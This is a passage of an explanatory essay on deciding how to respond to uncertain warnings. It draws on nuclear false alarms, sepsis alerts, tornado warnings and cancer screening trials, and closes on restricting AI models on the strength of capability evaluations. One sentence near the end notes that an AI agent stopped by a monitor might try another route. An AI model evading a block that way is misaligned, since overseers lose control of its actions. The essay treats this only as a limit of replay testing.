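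The table treats every response as final. Stopping for good is final, but people can lift some other measures early. If the pause costs 5 because it lasts ten days, and an inspection on the second day shows that the pump is sound, the pause costs only 1. Most flagged pumps are sound, so the average cost is close to 1, and pausing becomes the best response to a 1.8% risk.

The response also has to take effect within the lead time. If the failure is an hour away and a pause needs the signatures of two managers who are asleep, the night shift can use only the responses it can carry out alone.

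### Confirming with a second test

A second test changes the estimated probability of failure, and therefore the choice between the other responses, though it doesn't prevent failures itself. In the invented example with 100,000 cases, the sign flagged 90 dangerous cases and 4,995 harmless ones. Suppose staff give all of them a second test with a sensitivity of 90%, a false positive rate of 5%, and errors independent of the sign's. It flags 81 of the dangerous cases and about 250 of the harmless ones. A case flagged by both has about a 24% chance of ending in failure, up from 1.8% before the second test.

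The second test also clears 9 dangerous cases. If intervening costs 2 and prevents half of failures, missing those 9 loses 2,250, but not intervening in the cases the test clears saves about 9,500. The test is therefore worth using if it costs less than about 1.4 per case and is fast enough for the intervention to still work.

Of the 4,754 cases that the second test clears, 9 are still dangerous. That is 0.19%, almost twice the base rate of 0.1%. With the costs in the table, this risk is slightly too low to justify closer observation, let alone intervention. But if a failure cost more than about 2,100 instead of 500, intervening at a cost of 2 would be worthwhile even in the cleared cases. The test result then couldn't change the decision, so staff should skip the test and intervene.

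Staff can also use the responses in sequence, limiting exposure while they wait for the result, then pausing if it is positive or returning to normal if it is negative.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

The jump to 24% depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. Often they don't, because one problem can cause both to be wrong, much as one maintenance error disabled two of the emergency pumps at Turkey Point. Two sensors on a faulty power supply may both give falsely high readings, and two reviewers who read the same misleading summary may both raise a false alarm.

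Suppose some of the original false positives have a cause that always makes the second test wrong too, and the second test wrongly flags 5% of the others. The second test still detects 81 of the 90 dangerous cases.

| False positives with a shared cause | False positives after both tests | Chance of failure after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 24% |
| 10% | 724 | 10% |
| 50% | 2,622 | 3% |
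| All | 4,995 | 1.6% |

A shared cause in only a tenth of the false alarms removes more than half of the gain. In the last row, the second test does harm, because it clears 9 dangerous cases and no harmless ones. Its false positive rate across all harmless cases could still be 5% in every row, so evaluators would find the problem only by running the second test on the original sign's false positives.

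The best second test relies on different evidence from the first. Repeating a blood test on the same sample can reveal a laboratory error, but only a new sample can reveal that somebody put the wrong patient's name on the tube.

### When nobody can resolve an alert in time

Sometimes the second test is inconclusive, or the only person who understands the alert can't be reached. If nobody has decided in advance whether the activity should then stop or continue, it will usually continue. People easily come to treat an unresolved alert as a cleared one, but the probability of failure is still 1.8% if nobody has learned anything new.

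The default should be whichever response has the lowest expected loss at that probability, among those people can carry out in the time left. For a machine that is easy to restart, that will often be a pause, which also gives people time to investigate whether the pause is needed.

Pausing by default has two drawbacks. Anyone who can set off the alarm, including a competitor or a prankster, can shut down the activity. And if alerts often go unresolved, the pauses become so disruptive that managers will want to switch the monitor off.

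Pausing is also the wrong default when pausing is dangerous. Nobody should shut down an aircraft's only working engine in flight because of an odd sensor reading. Waiting can be dangerous in medicine too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality, so a doctor may have to start treating a likely case before confirming it.

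### Nuclear false alarms

With nuclear weapons, the response that people feared having to make would itself have been a catastrophe. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a mass Soviet missile launch. Software that simulated an attack for testing had somehow fed its data into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how the same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles. The agreement between the three command centres was not evidence of an attack, because they all got their data from NORAD.

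The satellites and radars provided the independent test. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo, released with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that the display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, while the radars were working normally and detected none. Launch-detection satellites showed nothing to support the display either. Officers noticed the inconsistencies within about a minute. An emergency conference, one level below the one that includes the president, judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes.

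Meanwhile, they took steps they could reverse. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

Other accounts are less reassuring. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to another National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. Brown was responsible for the system that had failed, so he had reason to stress how well people had coped.

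In one of these false alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning. The former CIA director Robert Gates dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. As Gates tells it, Brzezinski first heard that about 250 missiles were coming, then that 2,200 were. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before waking Carter. A minute before he meant to call the president, he learned that other warning systems had reported no launches.

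The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm in September 1983. A satellite system reported an American missile launch to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a command centre near Moscow. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Man Who Saved the World* recounts that he had a gut feeling something was wrong and, despite protocol and pressure to act quickly, told his superiors the alarm was false. The satellites had malfunctioned, apparently because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors might have attacked the United States in response.

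The default response to an unconfirmed warning of nuclear attack has to be not to launch. American systems gave at least five false warnings between October 1979 and June 1980, so an unconfirmed warning was very likely to be false. A country that always waits for confirmation might lose its missiles before it could use them. That is a reason to put missiles where they can survive an attack, such as on submarines, so that leaders don't have to decide in minutes.

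Even reversible steps may be dangerous if an opponent is watching. After a failed computer chip caused another false alarm in June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines. Soviet officers who detected such preparations could have taken them as signs of a coming attack. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official could not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

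Brown concluded that the people in the system were a reliable safeguard. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagrees. He argues that the result could have been much worse if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that officials were sceptical from the beginning partly because tensions were low. In a crisis, they would have thought an attack more likely from the start, and the same screens would have been more convincing. We can learn little about how people would handle a false alarm in a crisis from five that ended well in fairly calm times.

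NORAD also fixed the equipment. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* describes new checks for errors in outgoing messages and a separate site for testing software, which keeps test data out of the live system.

### The evacuation of Guadeloupe

A false alarm about a volcano is much less dangerous, so the default can be the opposite. In 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began to shake and throw out steam and ash. Scientists disagreed about whether magma was rising. In 1902, an eruption on the nearby island of Martinique had destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre and killed almost everyone there. The authorities in Guadeloupe moved tens of thousands of people away from the volcano for months. The volcano had more steam explosions, but not the major eruption they had feared.

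The evacuation may still have been the right decision. If officials reasonably believed there was a 5% chance of an eruption that would kill thousands, moving people was sensible, even though it would have looked unnecessary afterwards 19 times out of 20. The unrest inside the volcano was also real, so this was closer to overdiagnosis than to the NORAD alarm, in which the attack shown on the screens didn't exist. Checking the instruments more closely would have confirmed the unrest but not shown whether the volcano would erupt.

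Unlike a missile launch, an evacuation can be reversed, but it does more harm the longer it lasts, as residents lose wages, schooling and harvests. Officials therefore need to repeat the decision, perhaps every week, by comparing the risk of an eruption that week with the harm of another week away. Past losses are no reason either to continue the evacuation or to end it. Ending it is still hard, because officials will get far more blame for sending people home a day too early than for keeping them away a month too long.

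### Alarms in hospitals

Most people who respond to warnings get many of them, and their experience with earlier ones affects how they treat the next. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of "complacency" about handling false alerts. Clinicians call the same problem alert fatigue, and researchers have studied it closely for sepsis alerts.

Hundreds of American hospitals use software from Epic that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the original version on 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. At the cut-off they studied, the software gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the patients with sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the sensitivity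 as 33% and the positive predictive value as 12%.

Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so an alert nearly doubled the odds of sepsis. Many correct alerts were of little use because doctors were already treating the patient. The software identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Epic had reported better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the company's analysis used a different definition of when sepsis begins and wasn't wrong. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites areas under the ROC curve from 0.47,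 slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The software's errors were also linked to the doctors' judgement. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the software reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but only 53% when researchers used data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A doctor who takes such an alert as confirmation is partly counting her own suspicion twice. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, which the article attributes to fatigue and workload as well as to the software.

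Epic has since released a better version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original version. The cut-off needed to catch 60% was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copies another's cut-off could get far too many alerts or far too few.

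The number of alerts remains a problem because the software keeps rescoring the same patients. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The researchers calculated that if each alert silenced later ones for eight hours, there would be far fewer alerts, but the remaining ones would be no more accurate. Wong and colleagues therefore also suggest a second test, such as a quick bedside check by a nurse.

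Staff are more likely to use an alert that fits into their work. Roy Adams and colleagues studied TREWS, a different sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics, HealthDay (2022) reports. When clinicians acted on the alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*.

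This is encouraging, but nobody assigned patients at random to a quick or slow response. Staff may have responded faster on quieter wards, or to patients who were easier to diagnose and treat, so the study can't by itself prove that the quick response saved lives.

### Do false tornado warnings cost lives?

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters call this share the false alarm ratio, which is one minus the positive predictive value and differs from the false positive rate. They have long worried that people learn from false alarms to ignore the next warning.

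Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. They controlled for other differences, such as tornado strength and how much warning people got. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

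Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found a different result in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. They compared the false alarm ratio in each person's county with whether the person said they had taken action, such as sheltering, after an alert. The ratio did not predict the answers. Respondents guessed that the ratio was 39% on average, when the true average for their counties was about 87%, and their guesses were unrelated to the true figures.

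People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had taken action. This may be because people who often take shelter remember more of the occasions when no tornado came, so the result doesn't show that false alarms encourage people to shelter.

The studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories and could not survey those killed by tornadoes. An earlier national survey by Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms did take less protective action. No one study settles the question, but false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings somewhat, though the size of the effect is not well known.

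The sepsis results may apply better to people whose job involves handling alerts. The counties in the survey had about 13 tornado warnings each in five years, while a nurse may get several sepsis alerts in a shift. A family can take every tornado warning seriously, but a nurse who did the same with sepsis alerts might have no time for other work.

False alarms also take up people's time, whether or not they make people complacent. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion a year. At the time, forecasters issued warnings for whole counties. Warning only the people in a storm's path saves much of that time without raising the cut-off for issuing a warning.

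Raising the cut-off carries risks. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, an expert said that forecasters had begun to use a higher cut-off for warnings but had not become more skilful. They gave fewer false alarms but were more likely to miss tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit despite those risks.

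### A procedure for handling alerts

An organisation can settle most of this before the next alert arrives, when nobody is tired or under pressure. It needs four things.

1. **An alarm budget.** This is the number of alerts that staff can investigate properly in a given period, and the cut-off should keep alerts within it. Suppose a team can investigate 1,100 of the alerts from the 100,000 cases. The strict cut-off gives 1,072 alerts, so the team can check them all and will reach 73 of the 100 dangerous cases. The middle cut-off gives 5,085. If the team picks 1,100 of those at random, it will reach only about 20 dangerous cases, even though the sign has flagged 90. If the budget forces a cut-off that misses too many failures, the organisation needs more staff or a better sign.

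2. **A named person with authority to stop.** Someone on every shift should be able to pause the activity without asking permission, and a deputy should be able to do it if that person is away. Managers should judge the decision by what the person knew at the time. If they punish people for pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, they will get fewer pauses, including fewer of the necessary ones. For actions that nobody can undo, such as launching a missile, the rule should be the reverse, so that one person can refuse but no one can act alone.

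3. **A time limit.** Staff should have to resolve an alert while there is still time to respond. If the lead time is six hours and the response takes two, they have at most four hours to investigate. When the limit expires, the default takes effect without a further meeting.

4. **A condition for lifting the measure.** Whoever imposes a measure should write down which finding would end it and who will check. For the pump, the condition might be a new seal and a day of normal vibration. "When we are sure it is safe" is too vague, because nobody can ever be completely sure. The measure should also have an expiry date, after which it ends unless someone renews it and gives a reason. If ending it by accident could be catastrophic, the date should trigger a review instead.

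## Finding out whether early intervention helped

Even if a warning system flags every case heading for failure and staff respond to every alert in time, they may not prevent any failures, because acting early may work no better than acting later. To find out whether early action helped, people have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which they can't observe directly. Cancer researchers have a lot of experience with this problem because they have tested screening on hundreds of thousands of people and counted deaths for years afterwards.

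### Lead-time bias and length bias

Patients whose cancer was found by a scan usually live longer after diagnosis than patients who came in with symptoms, but this would be true even if early treatment were useless.

One reason is lead-time bias. Screening brings the diagnosis forward, which lengthens the time from diagnosis to death even if the date of death stays the same. Suppose everyone with a certain cancer is diagnosed at 66, when symptoms appear, and dies at 69, so five-year survival is 0%. If a scan finds the cancer at 62 and treatment does nothing, they all still die at 69 and spend four more years knowing they have cancer, but five-year survival rises to 100%.

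Length bias arises because slow-growing tumours stay detectable for longer than fast-growing ones, so a scan is more likely to find them. Suppose 100 people a year develop a fast tumour, which a scan can detect for six months before symptoms appear, and another 100 develop a slow one, detectable for four years. On any given day, 50 people have a detectable fast tumour and 400 have a detectable slow one. If 80% of fast tumours and 20% of slow ones are fatal, half of the patients diagnosed from symptoms will die of their tumours. Only 27% of those found by a single round of scans will die of theirs, even if early treatment does no good. An engineer who inspects pumps once a year has the same problem, because pumps with fast leaks tend to break down between inspections.

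Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which the tumour never causes harm. If 600 of 1,000 patients die within five years, survival is 40%. If another 1,000 people are diagnosed with harmless tumours, survival rises to 70%, even though 600 people still die.

Researchers can avoid these problems by randomly dividing people into two groups, offering screening to one, and counting deaths from the disease among everyone in each group from the day of the division. The date of diagnosis then doesn't matter, and finding extra harmless cases can't make the results look better.

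### Lung cancer in the United States

The National Lung Screening Trial enrolled 53,454 people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for 30 years. Researchers randomly assigned them to three annual screenings by either low-dose computed tomography (CT) or chest X-ray. *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (Aberle, Adams and colleagues, 2011) reports that 24% of the CT scans were positive and that 96.4% of those positives were false. About 39% of the CT group had at least one positive scan.

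Even so, the lung-cancer death rate was 20% lower in the CT group, with 356 deaths over about six years compared with 443 in the X-ray group. The researchers counted deaths caused by diagnosing or treating lung cancer as lung-cancer deaths, so the comparison included fatal complications. They estimated that screening 320 people prevented one death.

There were about 200 false positives for each death prevented. That was tolerable because doctors usually followed up a positive scan with more imaging, and only 0.06% of the false positives led to a major complication after an invasive procedure. If surgeons had instead operated on everyone with a positive scan, roughly 9,800 people without a confirmed cancer would have had lung surgery. About 1% of patients who had lung cancers removed in the trial died from the operation. At that rate, surgery would have killed about 98 of the 9,800, which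 is more than the 87 lung-cancer deaths that CT screening prevented.

The first results left open whether CT screening had prevented deaths or only delayed them. *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up* (2019) followed the participants for a median of 12 years. By then, 1,147 people in the CT group and 1,236 in the X-ray group had died of lung cancer. The gap of 89 deaths was almost the same as before, but in relative terms the difference was now only 8% and on the border of statistical significance, partly because cancers that developed after the screening ended had added deaths to both groups.

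Longer follow-up changed the estimate of overdiagnosis much more. At first the CT group had 119 more cancers than the X-ray group. The ASCO Post's *Some Lung Cancers Detected by Low-Dose CT in National Lung Screening Trial* describes an early estimate that more than 18% of the cancers found by CT might be harmless. After 11 years the gap was only 20 cancers, or about 3% of those found by CT, because many more cancers had since been diagnosed in the X-ray group. Most of the early excess was therefore lead time, meaning that CT had found cancers sooner than they would otherwise have been diagnosed. For slow-growing bronchioloalveolar carcinoma, however, the overdiagnosis estimate was still 79%.

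Whether screening lengthens life overall is harder to show. In the American trial's original results, 1,877 people in the CT group had died of any cause, compared with 2,000 in the X-ray group. But *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT in Smokers*, which combined eight trials, found 12% fewer lung-cancer deaths and did not prove that fewer people died overall. Lung cancer caused only about a quarter of the deaths in the American trial, so a 20% reduction in lung-cancer deaths lowers total deaths by about 5%, which a trial can easily fail to detect.

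After the trial, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended screening for people who met its criteria, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, agreed to pay for it, according to *Lung Cancer Screening, towards a Multidimensional Approach*. In 2021 the task force extended its recommendation to people aged 50 to 80 who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years.

Doctors also found a better way to handle small nodules. NELSON, a Dutch-Belgian trial, put low-risk nodules in an intermediate category and scanned them again after three or four months. *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening* puts false positives at 1.2% of scans in NELSON, compared with 23.3% in the American trial. Part of the improvement comes from relabeling, because almost 10% of NELSON's scans were classed as intermediate and those people still had to return for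 another scan.

### Ovarian cancer in the United Kingdom

More than 90% of women diagnosed with ovarian cancer at stage I, before it spreads, survive five years, compared with 13% of those diagnosed at stage IV, so earlier detection seemed likely to save lives. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021), in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*, tested whether screening did so among 202,638 women aged 50 to 74. A quarter had an annual blood test for CA125, a protein that often rises with ovarian cancer, and an ultrasound if their level was rising. Another quarter had an annual ultrasound, and half had no screening.

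The blood test did find cancers earlier. Compared with the unscreened group, the women who had it were diagnosed with 47% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers. After a median of 16 years, though, the death rates were nearly the same:

| Group | Women | Deaths from ovarian or tubal cancer | Deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, then ultrasound | 50,625 | 296 | 585 |
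| Ultrasound | 50,623 | 291 | 575 |
| No screening | 101,314 | 619 | 611 |

These small differences could easily be due to chance. For the blood test, the results are consistent with anything from 17% fewer deaths to 10% more, so a modest benefit is still possible.

Earlier results, after 11 years, had suggested about 15% fewer deaths with the blood test, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* projected those results over the women's lifetimes and called the outlook "promising", but warned that the long-term effect was very uncertain. Deaths from 2015 onwards showed no benefit.

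About 1% of women in every group were diagnosed with the disease, so overdiagnosis doesn't explain the failure. Menon and colleagues point out that stage III and IV cancers together fell by only about 10%, and they think the cancers caught early were probably aggressive ones that the available treatments could not cure even at stage I. In the blood-test group, 15% of the women with stage I cancer died of it, compared with 9% in the unscreened group. Treatment has improved since screening ended in 2011, but the researchers conclude that nobody can recommend screening the general population with these tests.

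### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics offered cheap thyroid ultrasound scans, and many people had one. Ahn, Kim and Welch showed in *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (2014) that the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate had stayed stable. They attributed the increase to overdiagnosis. More than 40,000 people were diagnosed in 2011, and most cases were papillary cancer, which has a ten-year survival rate of 98.6%, according to *A qualitative study of women’s views on overdiagnosis and screening*.

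Most of the patients who had surgery will need thyroid hormones for life. In *What overdiagnosis looks like*, Lumley (2014) quotes insurance data on more than 15,000 of them, of whom 11% had damage to the glands that control calcium and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. Clinics had a financial reason to keep scanning. Welch told The ASCO Post that the scans led to many biopsies and brought in a fair amount of money (*South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*).

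Nobody assigned Koreans to screening at random, so there was no control group. Dangerous thyroid cancers could in principle have become much more common while screening saved exactly enough people to keep the death rate level. Welch argues in MinnPost (2014) that if screening were saving lives, deaths would have fallen, or risen more slowly as the epidemic spread, instead of staying flat.

Later events support him. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015, while the death rate stayed steady. Richer people had more scans, diagnoses and surgical complications, but poorer people had a higher death rate. To check that richer people were not just sicker, the researchers looked at lung cancer and stroke, which thyroid scans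 can't affect, and found that richer people had fewer cases of both.

Three years is a short time to look for extra deaths from a slow cancer, so later data matter. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, which raises the question of whether doctors had begun to overlook dangerous cases. The answer depends partly on whether deaths are divided by the number of diagnosed patients or by the whole population. If 100 patients die each year and diagnoses fall from 40,000 to 20,000, deaths per diagnosed patient double even though no more people are dying. A rise in deaths per head of population would be much more worrying.

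Korean experts now advise against routine thyroid screening. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* dates the fall in diagnoses from 2012–13 and says overdiagnosis was a minor issue in Korea until 2014. The public argument about overdiagnosis therefore probably didn't start the fall.

### Why the results differed

| | Lung, United States | Ovary, United Kingdom | Thyroid, South Korea |
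|---|---|---|---|
| Most cancers found, if left alone | Dangerous | Dangerous | Harmless |
| Usual response to a suspicious result | Another scan | More tests, then surgery if the result persists | Biopsy, then often surgery |
| Early treatment compared with later treatment | Better for some patients | Little or no better | Little or no better for most patients |
| Deaths from the cancer | 20% fewer | No clear change | No clear change |

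In the rule *p* > *C*/(*eL*), *e* has to be the share of deaths that early treatment prevents and later treatment would not, because doctors treat unscreened patients once they have symptoms. For ovarian cancer, *e* was close to zero with the treatments then available, so no blood test could have been accurate enough to make screening worthwhile. In South Korea, the main problem was that *p*, the chance that a detected tumour would ever kill the patient, was tiny, while the surgery did lasting harm. Lung screening worked because *e* was large enough and *C* was small for most people with false positives.

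The same test can succeed in one group and fail in another. The American trial enrolled only heavy smokers, who are at high risk of dangerous tumours. *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis* reports that when hospitals promoted CT screening to Asian women, diagnoses of early-stage lung cancer rose more than sixfold, but diagnoses of late-stage cancer did not fall. This suggests that nearly all the extra cases were overdiagnosed.

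Overdiagnosis is also more common in older patients, because they are more likely to die of something else before the cancer causes harm. *Population impact of lung cancer screening in the United States*, a modeling study, projects about 15 overdiagnosed cases for every 100 deaths avoided. Almost three-quarters of those cases are in people in their seventies.

### When the feared event does not come

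Researchers who study medical screening can count deaths among thousands of people, but many precautions are meant to prevent a single event. If that event does not happen, people argue about whether the precaution worked or was never needed.

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Health officials feared a pandemic like the one in 1918, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, and the government suspended the program in December because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

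We can be fairly sure that the vaccine did not prevent a pandemic. The virus had months to spread before anyone was vaccinated, and most Americans never were. The unvaccinated served as a rough control group. If the vaccine had been holding back a pandemic, there should have been outbreaks among them and in other countries, but there were none.

As with the evacuation of Guadeloupe, the lack of a disaster doesn't prove that officials were wrong to prepare for one. Their response as the evidence changed is easier to criticise. By October the virus had not spread for months, including through the Southern Hemisphere's winter, so a pandemic was less likely than it had been in the spring. Some critics wanted the government to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. This would have avoided most of the harm if no pandemic came, but risked vaccinating people too late if one did.

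The Year 2000 computer repairs are harder to judge. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and few serious failures occurred when the date came.

Sceptics point out that countries and small firms that had done much less to prepare also had few serious problems. This is evidence that some of the spending was unnecessary, but the comparison is weaker than it is for swine flu. An organisation that did little could still benefit from other people's repairs, for example by using software that its supplier had corrected. Many of the places that did least also depended less on computers. After 1 January, people could fix failures as they appeared, often with methods that others had developed.

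Engineers had better evidence about individual systems. They could copy an unrepaired program, set the copy's clock forward and watch what happened. If the copy of a payroll program stopped working, the repair had prevented a real failure. Some faults got through. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages, and some of the women were wrongly told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

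Such tests can show that many repairs were necessary, but not how much damage would have followed without them. A few broken payroll programs would have been a nuisance, but thousands of failures on the same day could have slowed one another's repair, and nobody tested what would happen in that case. It is reasonable to conclude that the danger was real, that many repairs were worth making, and that nobody knows how much of the money was wasted.

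### Four ways to judge an intervention

People who expect to act on many warnings can plan better comparisons in advance.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The average effect of intervening | Failures too rare to count, and results in other settings |
| Cases just above and below a cut-off | The effect on borderline cases | The effect on the riskiest cases |
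| Running a warning system without acting on it | Accuracy and lead time | Whether the response works |
| Replaying past cases | What a system would have flagged, and when | What people would have done next |

A randomised trial gives the most convincing answer, but it often needs very many cases. Suppose an intervention halves a failure rate of 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 47,000 cases in each group. If the failure rate is one in a million, the trial needs about 47 million in each group.

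A trial needs fewer cases if it randomises only the flagged ones. In the earlier example with 100,000 cases, 5,085 were flagged, and 1.8% of those were heading for failure. A trial that intervenes in half of the flagged cases needs about 2,600 in each group, which in total is slightly more than the number flagged. Randomisation can also test whether a suspected danger is real, as in a trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology.

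If randomising is impossible, a cut-off can provide a comparison. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a score of 50 or more. Patients who score 49 are nearly the same as patients who score 50. If 3% of those scoring 49 have a stroke and 2% of those scoring 50 do, treatment probably prevented about a third of the strokes among borderline patients. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if nurses adjust scores to get certain patients treated, or if something else also changes at 50.

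The method is weakest when borderline cases rarely fail. In the example with 100,000 cases, the chance of failure just above the middle cut-off was about 0.17%. Detecting that an intervention halved this chance would take about 28,000 cases on each side, all close to the cut-off. Even a clear result near the cut-off wouldn't show how well the intervention works for cases with the highest scores, where it may do the most good.

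An organisation can also run a system silently, recording its alerts without showing them to staff. Nobody acts on the alerts, so they can't prompt an intervention that prevents the failure and makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. But staff may still notice and treat some of the same cases on their own, and a silent run doesn't test how they would respond to the alerts. The organisation also has to decide beforehand what to do if the system detects an emergency, because few people would accept letting a patient die to avoid affecting the results.

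Replaying past cases is cheaper and quicker, and it lets people study disasters without repeating them. OpenAI did this with the Hugging Face incident. A replay should include ordinary days as well as failures, so that it counts false positives. It is only reliable up to the first moment when someone would have acted differently. If a new alarm would have led an operator to shut down a pump at noon, the recording from one o'clock can't show what would have happened after the shutdown. Similarly, an AI agent or a fraudster might have tried another route after being stopped.

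These methods work well together. A hospital could replay old records to choose a cut-off, run the system silently for a few months to check it, and then show staff a random half of the alerts. It is best to do this while the system is new, before doctors trust the alerts too much to let any be hidden.

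## Restricting an AI model on the strength of evaluations

AI developers restrict models mainly to prevent disasters that no model has yet caused, so they can't count failures as cancer researchers count deaths. They rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a high score on a virology test is a warning sign, and the failure would be an attack by someone who used the model to make a weapon. Many steps separate the two, and the test measures few of them.

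### From a test score to a restriction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a typical procedure. OpenAI identifies how a model could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and the "Critical" threshold if its abilities would create a new kind of threat.

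Testers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they use tasks that resemble parts of the work.

1. Staff run automated tests. They have chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold.
2. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.
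3. If the model has crossed, the group judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough.
4. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

A model at the High level needs the safeguards before release. One at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do harm while still inside the company. The restrictions are usually milder than a ban. They include filters on requests, limits on who can use certain abilities, and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

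### Three rules for an unclear result

Test results near a threshold are often ambiguous. A developer could restrict a model only when tests show that it has crossed the threshold, whenever tests can't rule that out, or whenever the model comes within some margin of the threshold.

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true ability is 100 or more, and a test measures ability with random errors that have a standard deviation of 10. A developer who wants to be about 95% confident that a model is dangerous before restricting it will restrict only models that score above 116. One who wants to be about 95% confident that a model isn't dangerous before leaving it unrestricted will restrict any model that scores above 84. A third developer restricts every model that scores above 70. The table gives the chance that each developer restricts a model.

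| True ability | Crossing shown | Crossing not ruled out | Margin of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (harmless) | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| 80 (harmless) | 0% | 34% | 84% |
| 90 (harmless) | 0.5% | 73% | 98% |
| 110 (dangerous) | 27% | 99.5% | 100% |
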